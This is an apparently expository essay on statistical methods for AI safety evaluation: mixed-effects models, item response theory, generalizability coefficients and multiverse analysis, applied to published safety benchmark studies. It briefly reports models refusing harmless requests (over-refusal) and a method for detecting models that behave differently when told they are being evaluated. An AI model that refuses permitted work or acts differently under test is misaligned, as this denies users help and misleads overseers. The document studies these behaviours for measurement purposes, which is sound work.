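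*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each language model like one human participant and gives it a random intercept. An interaction term lets the effect of the prompt differ between people and language models as groups, but there is no random slope to let it differ from one language model to another.

Treating models as random effects is reasonable only if a new model resembles the tested ones. Gringras chose leading models from six companies in early 2026, so the prediction interval is a poor guide to small open-weight models or models released several years later.

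The tested models should also be independent of each other. Treating Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations of 16 models as 61 independent models would make the average effect look far more certain than it is. An extra random effect for the underlying model, or for the company that made it, would account for the similarity between configurations that share a model or company.

### Too few models and failed fits

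The number of models usually limits how precisely a study can estimate the variation in a random slope more than the number of items does. Suppose the true effects vary between models with a standard deviation, ω, of 3 points, and a study measures five models with standard errors of 3 points each. The estimate of ω will be exactly zero about a quarter of the time, because the observed spread will be no larger than expected from noise alone. A tester who took the zero literally would wrongly report that all models react the same way.

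Software often flags such an estimate as a singular fit, which means that a variance is zero or a correlation is exactly 1 or −1. Researchers usually respond by simplifying the regression. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), on how people and language models judge "if" statements, reports singular fits with a full set of random slopes and uses only random intercepts for the language models instead. This did little harm to comparisons between models because each language model had its own regression. In a single regression for all models, the same simplification would remove the term that represents a crossover.

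A safer first step is to drop the correlation between intercepts and slopes and keep the slopes. If that fails too, a tester can estimate each model's effect separately and then calculate the spread, as in the sycophancy example.

With enough groups, a test can show whether adding a random slope, which lets an effect vary between groups, improves a regression's fit. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares a regression with random intercepts for moral dilemmas to one that also lets the effect of repeated presentation differ between dilemmas. The random slope clearly improved the fit (χ² = 110.5, p < 0.001). With only five language models, a nonsignificant result from such a test would be weak evidence that the effect is the same across models.

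### NIST AI 800-3 and HiBayES

Two government bodies have recently promoted mixed-effects models for AI testing. One is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the guide *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. The guide distinguishes two things that a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

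The same score can estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because another set of similar questions might have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three capability benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). Estimates of generalized accuracy from mixed-effects models were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision depends on more assumptions about the data.

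The regressions also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. NIST reports a difference that these averages hid: answers to any single question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but accuracy varied more from question to question.

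None of these results estimates how much a condition's effect varies between models. Generalized accuracy extends a result to new questions, while a prediction interval for a safeguard or scaffold has to extend it to new models. NIST's distinction would still work for separating the average effect over named models from the average effect over similar models.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's framework for fitting a Bayesian version of mixed-effects regressions. The framework combines the data with a prior, which is a statement of which values are plausible before anyone sees the results. The researchers built it partly for agent tests, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and there may be fewer than 20 results to analyse.

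One example compares two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two coding tests and two reading tests. The mixed-effects model gives each of them an overall level, separate coding and reading levels that vary around it, and a level for each test, so the gap between them can differ from test to test. On one coding test, estimated accuracy was 47% to 53% for GPT-4o and 34% to 40% for Claude. On one reading test, it was 80% to 83% for GPT-4o and 75% to 78% for Claude.

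HiBayES can therefore represent effects that differ between models, but this example doesn't measure how much they differ. The formula has no shared term for coding being harder than reading, so a single standard deviation covers both the difficulty the models have in common and the difference between them. To estimate ω, a tester would need to add an average effect and a random slope around it, which the framework allows.

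The choice of prior would then matter a lot. In the published examples, the prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 in log-odds. Claude's scores of 47% on coding and 84% on reading are about 1.8 apart on that scale. Such a gap was almost impossible under the prior, but about 8,000 answers were enough to override the prior.

A random slope for models would not have that protection, because each model supplies only one effect, and just five effects would have to outweigh the prior. If a tester used the same prior for the variation in the sycophancy effects, the estimate of ω would drop from about 0.7 to roughly 0.3, even with 500 items per condition. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis to see whether the results look plausible. This would reveal the problem, because the simulations would almost never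 produce a reversal as large as the one between Opus and Llama 4.

### Item response theory

Educational testing has a closely related method called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions together. Zhang and colleagues used it in their study of ten languages, with models as the test takers and safety as the ability. For model j, prompt i and language L, their equation is

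logit(P(safe)) = αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]

The first pair of brackets describes the model:

- θⱼ is the model's general safety.
- δⱼL is how much safer or less safe the model is in language L than its general safety would predict.

The second pair describes the difficulty of responding safely:

- βᵢ is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- γL is the extra difficulty of language L for all models and prompts.
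- τᵢL is any further difficulty of that prompt in that language.

The multiplier αᵢ measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so their values for other languages are differences from English.

With αᵢ set to 1 and δ and τ left out, this is the regression with an intercept for each model and item and one shared effect of language. Adding δ plays the same role as adding a random slope. For example, two models with θ = 0.5 both respond safely to a prompt with βᵢ = −2 about 92% of the time in English. In a language with γ = 0.5, the one with δ = −0.5 drops to 82%, while the one with δ = +1 rises to 95%.

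Zhang and colleagues found that in languages other than English, δ was mostly negative for GPT and Claude models and mostly positive for Grok and DeepSeek, in line with the raw unsafe rates.

The term τ measures differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is harder for one group of test takers than for another group of equal ability. Here, τ shows which prompts become unusually hard or easy in a particular language. It can reveal opposite effects on different prompts that cancel out in a single model's score, just as δ can reveal opposite effects on different models.

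The data alone can't separate τ from γ. If every prompt is harder in Swahili, the reason could be the language itself or a separate problem with each prompt. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. They also used a prior that shrinks most of the other values of τ toward zero but allows a few large ones. The division between language difficulty and prompt difficulty therefore depends partly on those choices.

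The equation also gives each model a single general level of safety, which is reasonable only if models that do well on one kind of prompt tend to do well on the others. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the strongest common pattern in the responses with the next strongest. They used a cutoff of 3 for the ratio, which was 7.4 on their main dataset but only 3.3 on their second. Both datasets consist mainly of harmful requests, and a mix of bias, sycophancy and over-refusal tests could easily fail the same check.

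## Whether one overall safety number can rank models

Ranking models by one overall safety score makes sense only if models that do well on some safety tests also tend to do well on others. If they don't, the ranking depends on which tests go into the average. Gringras's scaffold experiment and three studies with more models provide evidence on how strongly safety scores correlate.

### How much of the variation comes from models

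Variance decomposition divides the total variation in a set of results among the features of the experiment. The usual measure is eta-squared:

η² = sum of squares for one source / total sum of squares

Gringras calculated it for the 60,112 responses in the scaffold experiment, each scored 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. Rows with a multiplication sign show interactions.

| Source | Share of variance |
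|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

(The shares don't quite add up to 100% because the missing Gemini sycophancy records leave the design unbalanced.)

Most of the variation is between items that share a model, benchmark and scaffold, since a model typically responds safely to some and unsafely to others. The benchmark also accounts for a large share of the variation because the tests differ so much in difficulty. Without a scaffold, models gave safe responses to 33.8% of sycophancy items and 90.8% of BBQ items. These differences in difficulty don't affect a ranking if every model takes the same tests.

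A ranking depends on how much models differ overall and on how much those differences change from one benchmark to another, and the second effect is slightly larger. For example, without a scaffold, GPT-5.2 came second of five models on sycophancy and Llama 4 came last. On XSTest/OR-Bench, the published rates and item counts imply scores of about 82% for Llama 4, second of six models, and about 55% for GPT-5.2, the lowest.

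### Why 0.5% of the variance is not negligible

Gringras's table labels the scaffold and model-by-scaffold shares "negligible", but with yes-or-no outcomes a large effect can account for a small share of variance. Suppose half of the responses come from a condition with 55% safety and half from one with 45%. With p as the average safety rate, the condition's share is

(difference / 2)² / (p × (1 − p)) = 0.05² / 0.25 = 1%

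A change that makes one response in ten unsafe would therefore account for 1% of the variance. A fall in the share of safe responses from 75% to 25% would account for only a quarter of it.

Pooled safety in the experiment was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with a multi-agent scaffold (where a second copy of the model criticises the first answer) and 68.6% with map-reduce. The drop under map-reduce accounts for nearly all of the scaffold's 0.5%, and it means one extra unsafe response for every 14 items, which few companies would call negligible.

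Effects in opposite directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the scaffold row even smaller. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 19 percentage points and raised XSTest/OR-Bench scores by about 8. The scaffold row includes only the average of such effects. The differences between benchmarks are counted in the scaffold-by-benchmark row, which is about three times as large. For Mistral Large 2, the gap between the best and worst scaffold averaged 17.3 points per benchmark, yet the choice of scaffold accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in that model's results.

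The widest gap between scaffolds was for DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA. The multi-agent scaffold raised its score by 9.7 points and map-reduce lowered it by 37.8, a gap of 47.5 points. This gap contributes only about 1% of the total variance, because these responses make up about 5% of the data and most of the variance comes from differences between items.

The model-by-scaffold row also leaves out much of the sycophancy reversal, because it averages each model's change over all the benchmarks. Without a three-way interaction, the expected change for one model on one benchmark is the model's average change plus the benchmark's average change, minus the overall change. For Opus 4.6 on sycophancy under map-reduce, that is −15.5 + 0.4 − (−7.3), or about −8 points. For Llama 4 it is about +9. The actual changes were −16.8 and +18.8, so roughly half of the reversal comes from the three-way interaction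 between model, scaffold and benchmark. The table includes that interaction in "everything else". In a separate row, its share would be about 0.8 percentage points, more than either of the "negligible" shares.

### Generalizability theory

Variance shares describe only the tests used. Someone choosing a model would also want to know whether the ranking would hold on other tests. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, addresses this by treating the tests used as a sample of possible tests.

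Here the models are the objects being measured, and the benchmarks and scaffolds are samples from all those that a tester could have used. The generalizability coefficient is

G = V(m) / [V(m) + V(m×s)/S + V(m×b)/B + V(m×s×b)/(S×B)]

- V(m) is the variance in models' overall safety, averaged over all the possible benchmarks and scaffolds.
- V(m×s) is the variance in how models react to particular scaffolds.
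- V(m×b) is the variance in how models do on particular benchmarks, relative to their overall level.
- V(m×s×b) is the remaining variance, including noise.
- S and B are the numbers of scaffolds and benchmarks in the average.

G doesn't include a benchmark's average difficulty, because that affects all models equally. G ranges from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between the same models' averages on two separate samples of tests.

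Gringras got G = 0.251 using the five models with complete data, four benchmarks and four scaffold conditions, including "no scaffold". The estimate of V(m) was about 0.00069, equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points between models. The published figures imply that V(m×b) was about ten times as large, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Averaging over four benchmarks divides V(m×b) by four, which still leaves more than twice V(m).

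If scores follow a normal distribution, an average with a G of 0.25 would put two randomly chosen models in the right order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gringras projects that G would rise to 0.51 with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, which would put about 75% of pairs in the right order. Most of that increase would come from the extra benchmarks. With the original four benchmarks, G would stay below 0.3 even with an unlimited number of scaffolds.

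If a leaderboard is meant to rank models only on its own benchmarks, a model's strength on those benchmarks is part of what it is meant to measure, so V(m×b)/B also belongs in the numerator. The same figures then give a coefficient of about 0.9. The average is thus a fairly stable summary of these four benchmarks across scaffolds, but a poor guide to how the models would rank on others. Readers who take a headline score as a measure of "safety" are relying on it as a guide to those other benchmarks.

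### What five models can establish

These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the average could be anywhere from useless to quite good for ranking models on new tests. Gringras calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from the original five, with repeats allowed. Each draw contains only 3.4 different models on average, so the limits of the interval are rough too.

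The sensitivity analyses give very different estimates with similar intervals:

| Data | G | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| All six models, allowing for Gemini's missing results | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |
| Before removing invalid records | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |

The last row matches the paper's first version, from March 2026, which reported G = 0.000 and concluded that no consistent dimension of overall safety existed. It also projected that adding benchmarks and scaffolds would leave G at zero. Some of the apparent disagreement between benchmarks came from a data error, because that version included the mislabelled Gemini records, in which the model came second on BBQ and last on sycophancy.

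The zero was also misleading because, as with random slopes, a zero estimate from so few models is weak evidence that the true variance is zero. The calculation gave a V(m) of −0.00034, which Gringras set to zero.

The results from the five models show that benchmarks can rank models differently, but they can't show how reliable safety composites usually are. Gringras says the result turns a principled objection to composites into an "empirical constraint", but acknowledges that the interval weakens this claim. The interval weakens the claim a lot, because the data are also consistent with a G of 0.8.

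G also depends on which models are in the pool. The five are leading models with fairly similar overall scores, which keeps V(m) small. Adding much less safe models would increase V(m) and G even if the benchmarks stayed the same.

### The case for one number

The best evidence for a single number comes from Zhang and colleagues' ten-language study. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden traits that could explain why models that pass some items also tend to pass others. (Statisticians call these traits factors, but they are different from the factors that a tester varies on purpose.)

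On MultiJail, the strongest trait accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the next. The prompts cover 18 categories of harm, from weapons to self-harm, and models that were safer in one category were generally safer in the others. Estimates of general safety from two halves of the data correlated at 0.995.

High refusal rates could have made the categories look more alike than they are. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly items in the same category remained correlated after accounting for general safety. The average was 0.027, well below the usual warning level of 0.2. They also cite research that traced refusal to a single direction in models' internal activations, which would explain why refusals of different harms are correlated.

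Noise can make one trait look like several. Zhang and colleagues simulated models that differed in only one trait, and the main component accounted for 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten. Their second dataset, XSafety, had one response per prompt, so its lower ratio of 3.31 may understate how much the models' refusals have in common.

However, the large gap between the eight Grok configurations without reasoning and most of the rest could produce a strong first trait even if the other configurations showed little consistency.

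Even if safety is a single trait, it can be scored in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues ranked the configurations by raw unsafe rate and again by the item response model's estimate of general safety. The two rankings correlated at about 0.81, but 43% of configurations moved by ten or more places.

### Three traits in eight benchmarks

MultiJail can't show whether models that refuse harmful requests are also safe in other ways. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, running eight benchmarks on up to 192 models. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then applied factor analysis to the eight abilities of the 134 models with complete scores to look for traits common to several benchmarks.

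One trait accounted for 47% of the variance in abilities, two for 69% and three for 77%. They named the three traits after the benchmarks that went together:

- Refusal strictness covers three sets of harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should decline.
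- Contextual harm covers AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a benchmark about health requests.

The evidence against a single trait is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Some of the statistical criteria favoured two traits, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

The names are also only approximate, since a test of whether models decline requests was grouped under truthfulness. The groups happen to match the scoring methods. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the first group, and only the two under contextual harm were scored by searching for set phrases. The two under truthfulness were scored with a classifier and a text-similarity model. Some of the separation between the three traits could therefore come from the scoring methods.

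That can't explain the opposite effects within the first group, where language models scored both the harmful and the harmless requests. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

These opposing effects make a plain average harder to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to reproduce the ranking from 25 well-chosen items. The short test's ranking correlated with the full one at 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that refusing harmless requests raised the average, the correlation rose to 0.96.

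The reversed average is more consistent, but it measures only strictness. The original average is therefore the better basis for choosing a model, even though it takes more items to estimate.

### An audit of HELM Safety

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used the HELM Safety leaderboard's results for 81 models to examine whether it measures even the narrower trait of refusing harmful requests. Four of its five benchmarks include harmful requests. The average pass rate was between 92% and 94% on three of them, which left few differences between models to analyse, and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench.

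HarmBench had 398 usable items: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests set in a longer scenario and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues fitted several item response models to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the other 20%. The best model with one trait gave the actual outcome a typical probability of about 72%. A model with a separate trait for each type of item raised this to 77% and did better in all five random splits of the data.

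Copyright requests probably account for most of the difference. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends heavily on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising danger. When Stewart and colleagues removed these requests and compared statistical models with one and two traits, the typical probabilities were about 75% and 76%, respectively. The two-trait model still did better in every split, but a single score for the remaining items would lose little information.

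Mixing item types can also distort comparisons between developers. When OpenAI and Anthropic models were matched on overall HarmBench ability, 13 items still showed a difference between the two companies' models. When the models were matched separately for each type of item, only one item did.

This doesn't prove that the other 12 differences were artificial. Matching on a narrower score can also hide a real difference between companies, because the score includes the items under test. The groups were small too, with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

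### Which scores belong in the same average

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different mixes of behaviour. The table shows how strongly pairs of measures correlated across models. The two rows about request types within HarmBench come from Stewart and colleagues, and the others come from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
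| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 |
| Direct and scenario requests in HarmBench | 0.79 |
| Refusal strictness and contextual harm | 0.65 |
| Direct and copyright requests in HarmBench | 0.45 |
| Refusal strictness and truthfulness | 0.01 |
| HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, and OR-Bench-Hard | −0.67 to −0.77 |

A model that refuses one kind of harmful request will probably refuse others, which fits the single dominant trait on MultiJail. But how often a model refuses harmful requests barely predicts how truthful it is, and a model that refuses more of them will probably also refuse more harmless requests.

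One number can therefore give a reasonable ranking of models by how reliably they refuse harmful requests, as long as the test conditions stay the same. It would still be a poor way to rank models with similar scores. Even two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.89 would put about 15% of pairs of models in opposite orders. Once an average also includes truthfulness and over-refusal, the ranking depends largely on how much weight each gets.

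The low G in the scaffold experiment is unsurprising, because a single number works best for refusal of harmful requests, and only 125 of the experiment's 2,617 items tested that. The rest tested social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy and needless refusals.

### How models with a common trait can change in opposite directions

Even a perfect common trait wouldn't mean that a change of condition affects all models in the same way. In this invented example, three models receive requests about weapons and fraud under two conditions, and the cells show measured safety:

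| | Weapons, condition 1 | Fraud, condition 1 | Weapons, condition 2 | Fraud, condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Model C | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Mean | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

Within each condition, the scores for weapons and fraud are perfectly correlated, so one number ranks the models correctly for both. But moving to condition 2 lowers A's scores by 20 points and raises B's and C's by 10. The average effect across the three models is zero, even though B overtakes A.

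Factor analysis of results from condition 1 can't predict this, because it uses only the differences between models in that condition. The common trait suggests that if A becomes less safe on weapons, it will probably become less safe on fraud too, but it gives no reason to expect the same of B.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, one trait was dominant on MultiJail, but changing the language still generally moved GPT and Claude models in one direction and Grok and DeepSeek models in the other.

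A model's position on the common trait can also change a lot with the test conditions. As part of a method for detecting models that behave differently during tests, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a system prompt telling models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every item, estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69, on a scale where the standard deviation between models is about 1. If the other models were tested without the instruction, an increase of this size would move an average model ahead of about 95% of them.

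## How multiverse analysis tests a result against other analytic choices

The ReAct scaffold seemed to help Gemini 3 Pro on multiple-choice tests under one rule for treating unreadable answers and to harm it under another. Both rules are defensible, so a reader who sees only one result can't tell that the other rule would reverse the direction of the effect.

A multiverse analysis repeats an analysis in every defensible way and reports all the results. Each specification is one complete set of choices about data, scoring and statistical model, and the multiverse is the collection of all these specifications.

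### From one data set to 120 results

Steegen and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Their example is a crossover interaction. Psychologists had reported that single women were less religious at the fertile point of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012 in a study of 275 women).

The psychologists had made five choices that could have gone another way. They had to decide which days count as fertile, how to predict the next period, who counts as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or women who were unsure of their dates. Steegen and colleagues listed reasonable options for each choice, taking them where possible from the same team's other papers, and crossed them:

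5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 specifications

They dropped 60 self-contradictory combinations and ran the other 120. Only seven, or about 6%, gave a significant interaction, which is close to the 5% that chance would produce on average if fertility had no effect.

In the psychologists' second study, of 502 women, the interaction for social political attitudes was significant in 49% of the 210 specifications. Much of the disagreement came from how the analysis classified women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner". The interaction was significant almost every time when the analysis counted them as single, and never when it counted them as being in a relationship. A clearer survey question could settle which classification is correct, which further statistical analysis can't do.

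### Specification curves and the test for chance

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) added a standard graph and a significance test. The graph orders the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the options that produced each one below it. Readers can immediately see whether all the low estimates share an option.

Researchers tried the method on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Combining the options for five analytic choices, such as which storms to exclude as outliers, gave 1,728 specifications. Feminine names were associated with more deaths in 1,704 of them, but the result was statistically significant in only 37.

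To find out how many significant results chance alone would produce, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled data set. Shuffling breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data intact. In 425 of the 500 shuffled sets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the p-value for the whole curve was 0.85.

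The 99% agreement on direction wasn't significant either (p = 0.156). All the specifications reuse the same data, so if chance pushes one estimate up, it usually pushes the others up too. This means every specification can show an effect in the same direction by chance alone.

Their other example used an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively Black names got about 3 percentage points fewer callbacks, and this gap was significant in 85 of 90 specifications (p < 0.002 for the number of significant results). The experiment had also reported an interaction in which a better résumé helped Black applicants less, but this was significant in only 13 of the 90 (p = 0.162). Interactions have larger standard errors than main effects, so a weak curve for an interaction may just mean that the study was too small.

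### A worked example with 18 specifications

Gringras used three choices for the main specification curve in the scaffold experiment:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | all four; without sycophancy; without XSTest/OR-Bench |
| Models | all six; without Opus 4.6; without DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Unreadable answers | count as unsafe; leave out |

Crossing them gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. Each is a logistic regression that estimates one effect for each of the three scaffolds, so the full curve has 54 estimates.

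The published rates are detailed enough to work out 12 of the 18 map-reduce effects by hand, at least roughly. This table averages the models' changes in measured safety, in percentage points, giving each model equal weight:

| | All six models | Without Opus | Without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks, unreadable = unsafe | −7.0 | −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Without sycophancy, unreadable = unsafe | −8.8 | −7.5 | −7.0 |
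| Without XSTest/OR-Bench, unreadable = unsafe | −10.5 | −9.7 | −8.0 |
| Without XSTest/OR-Bench, unreadable left out | −10.0 | −9.8 | −6.9 |

The estimates range from −10.5 to −5.3. The choice of benchmarks affects the estimate most. Leaving out XSTest/OR-Bench makes the drop larger because map-reduce raised scores on that test. The rule for unreadable answers matters much less here than it did for Gemini under ReAct.

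### What the scaffold experiment's curves found

Gringras reports the full curve in odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of a safe response with the scaffold divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 means safe responses are less likely with the scaffold. For map-reduce, all 18 odds ratios were significant and between 0.51 and 0.73, with a median of 0.62. If a model gives 76% safe responses without a scaffold, an odds ratio of 0.73 corresponds to a drop to about 70%, and 0.51 to a drop to about 62%.

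The results for the other two scaffolds are harder to interpret. Without correction for the number of specifications, multi-agent had 15 results with p-values below 0.05 and ReAct had 12. At least two of ReAct's 12 were improvements in safety. These probably came from specifications that left out XSTest/OR-Bench, the test on which ReAct lowered scores by 5.2 points. ReAct changed scores by less than one point on each of the other three tests. A count of significant results should therefore separate improvements from declines.

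A second, exploratory curve varied nine choices across five models, giving 384 specifications. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of them. It lowered safety in 249 of those 256, significantly in 233, and the median odds ratio was 0.76.

The main analysis found a significant fall of 0.8 points for the multi-agent scaffold, but 74.2% of its results in the wider curve were significant improvements. Gringras calls the multi-agent results inconsistent. One likely reason is that the scaffold lowered BBQ scores by 7.6 points and raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1, so whether the average rises or falls depends on how much weight BBQ gets.

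Gringras planned to test the curve with 500 shuffles but reports no such test. One way to run it would be to toss a coin for each item and, on heads, swap the "no scaffold" and "map-reduce" labels for all six models together. Repeating all 18 regressions after each shuffle would show how often chance produces a curve as consistent as the real one. For map-reduce, the test would almost certainly rule out chance, because the pooled effect is about 17 standard errors from zero. The test would be more useful for ReAct and multi-agent, whose effects are small.

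### A keyword scorer against a model judge

All 18 specifications use the same scoring method, but for free-text answers the choice of method can matter more than any of the three choices Gringras varied. An earlier version of the paper used keywords to identify refusals, and the current version uses a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash.

The two methods often disagree. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.35 over 11,622 responses. Kappa is 1 when two scorers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Gemini 3 Flash and a second judge model, Opus 4.6, reached a kappa of 0.86 on a smaller sample.

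Gringras compared the keyword scorer and the judge on five exploratory findings:

| Finding | Keyword scorer | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in needless refusals under map-reduce | −15.3 pp | −13.7 pp |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 pp | 0.0 pp |
| DeepSeek's "softening" on borderline requests | −14.2 pp | +3.6 pp |
| Calls inside the scaffold that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
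| Differences in where models refuse, inside the scaffold or in the final answer | three distinct types | distinct on clear-cut requests, similar on borderline ones |

Only the finding about needless refusals held up. By Gringras's count, the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated the other four. (Gringras labels the finding about agreement "reversed", but under the judge it simply disappears.)

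The keyword scorer tends to mistake an agent's long reasoning for partial compliance. Scaffolds produce more of that reasoning, so the errors are more common in the scaffolded condition and don't cancel out when the analyst subtracts one condition's score from the other's.

### How a stable curve can hide a crossover

A specification curve for a pooled effect tests whether the average holds under other analytic choices, not whether it describes any of the models. For example, a safeguard might lower model A's safety by 12 to 18 points, depending on the specification, and raise model B's by the same amount in each one. The pooled effect would then be zero in all 18 specifications, and a reader could easily take the flat curve as strong evidence that the safeguard does nothing.

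More specifications wouldn't help, because every one of them averages over both Opus and Llama 4, whose scores change in opposite directions. Leaving out one model at a time would at least hint at this. In the sycophancy test, the average change under map-reduce is +0.5 points with all five models, +4.8 without Opus and −4.1 without Llama 4. These averages are still much smaller than the changes in the two models themselves, which are −16.8 for Opus and +18.8 for Llama 4.

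The solution is to draw a separate curve for each model. This table breaks down the "all six models" column of the worked example:

| Change under map-reduce (pp) | All benchmarks | Without sycophancy | Without XSTest/OR-Bench | Same, unreadable left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −17.7 | −23.1 | −25.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −15.2 | −14.7 | −10.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | −9.3 | −11.5 | −11.7 |
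| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | −7.8 | −11.1 | −9.4 |
| Llama 4 | +0.9 | −3.3 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | +0.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |

DeepSeek and Opus lose more than 10 points in every column. Llama 4 and Gemini change by no more than about 3 points, and whether they gain or lose depends on the specification. The pooled curve correctly shows that map-reduce lowers the average, but it would badly mislead someone who planned to use Gemini.

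Even these curves don't show the sycophancy crossover, because each column either averages sycophancy with other tests or leaves it out. In the averages, a fall of about 7 points on BBQ and TruthfulQA mostly offsets Llama 4's large gain on sycophancy. Seeing the crossover requires a separate curve for each model on each benchmark.

With one model and one benchmark, though, only the rule for unreadable answers remains from Gringras's three choices. A useful curve would need new choices, such as which answer the program reads when a response contains several, or whether to measure the change in points or log-odds.

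An analyst can also draw a curve for the interaction, as Steegen and colleagues did in their study of religiosity. For two models, the curve plots the difference between their changes. Llama 4's change minus Opus's is 16.4, 11.9, 13.7 and 9.0 points in the four columns above, so the change under map-reduce is more favorable for Llama 4 in all of them. On sycophancy alone, the difference is 35.6 points.

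The analyst should choose the pair of models for this kind of curve before seeing the results, or choose it using half of the items and draw the curve from the other half. Picking the two most extreme models in each specification would produce a large interaction every time, even if the differences between models were only noise.

The shuffle also has to change, because swapping the condition labels removes the average effect along with the interaction and so can't test the interaction alone. A better method is to keep each model's two responses to an item together and shuffle which model each pair belongs to. This preserves the average effect but removes any link between the effect and a particular model. The method works less well when models have very different starting scores, because the top and bottom of the scoring scale limit their changes differently.

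### Multiverse studies of fairness and language models

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied multiverse analysis to machine-learning fairness. They vary choices in building and testing a system, such as which algorithm to use, how to code a protected attribute like race, where to set the decision threshold, and how to define fairness. They calculate fairness and performance for each combination of choices instead of testing a hypothesis. Gringras cites the work as showing that design choices substantially change measured fairness.

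Multiverse analysis is meant to counter "fairness hacking", in which a developer tries many combinations of analytic choices and reports one that makes the system look fair. A developer could do the same with a safety score by trying several judges or prompt formats. Publishing the results for every combination makes this much harder.

Multiverse studies of language-model evaluation still seem rare. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) systematically varies the judge model in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts. The closest example for safety is the study that gave one judge model twelve versions of its instructions. Its results form a curve with twelve specifications, but only the instructions vary.

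*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) covers multiverse analysis of research that uses language models to classify texts. Its reanalysis of one published study found that XLM-RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, failed completely in 36 cases because of poor training settings. Published papers rarely mention such failures because researchers normally tune the settings and report the best version. An older, much simpler method performed about as well as several deep-learning methods, and larger language models weren't reliably better.

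In safety tests, dropping a specification that crashes or produces mostly unreadable output can make the curve look more stable than it is. The analyst should at least report how many specifications failed and which options they shared.

### Objections to the method

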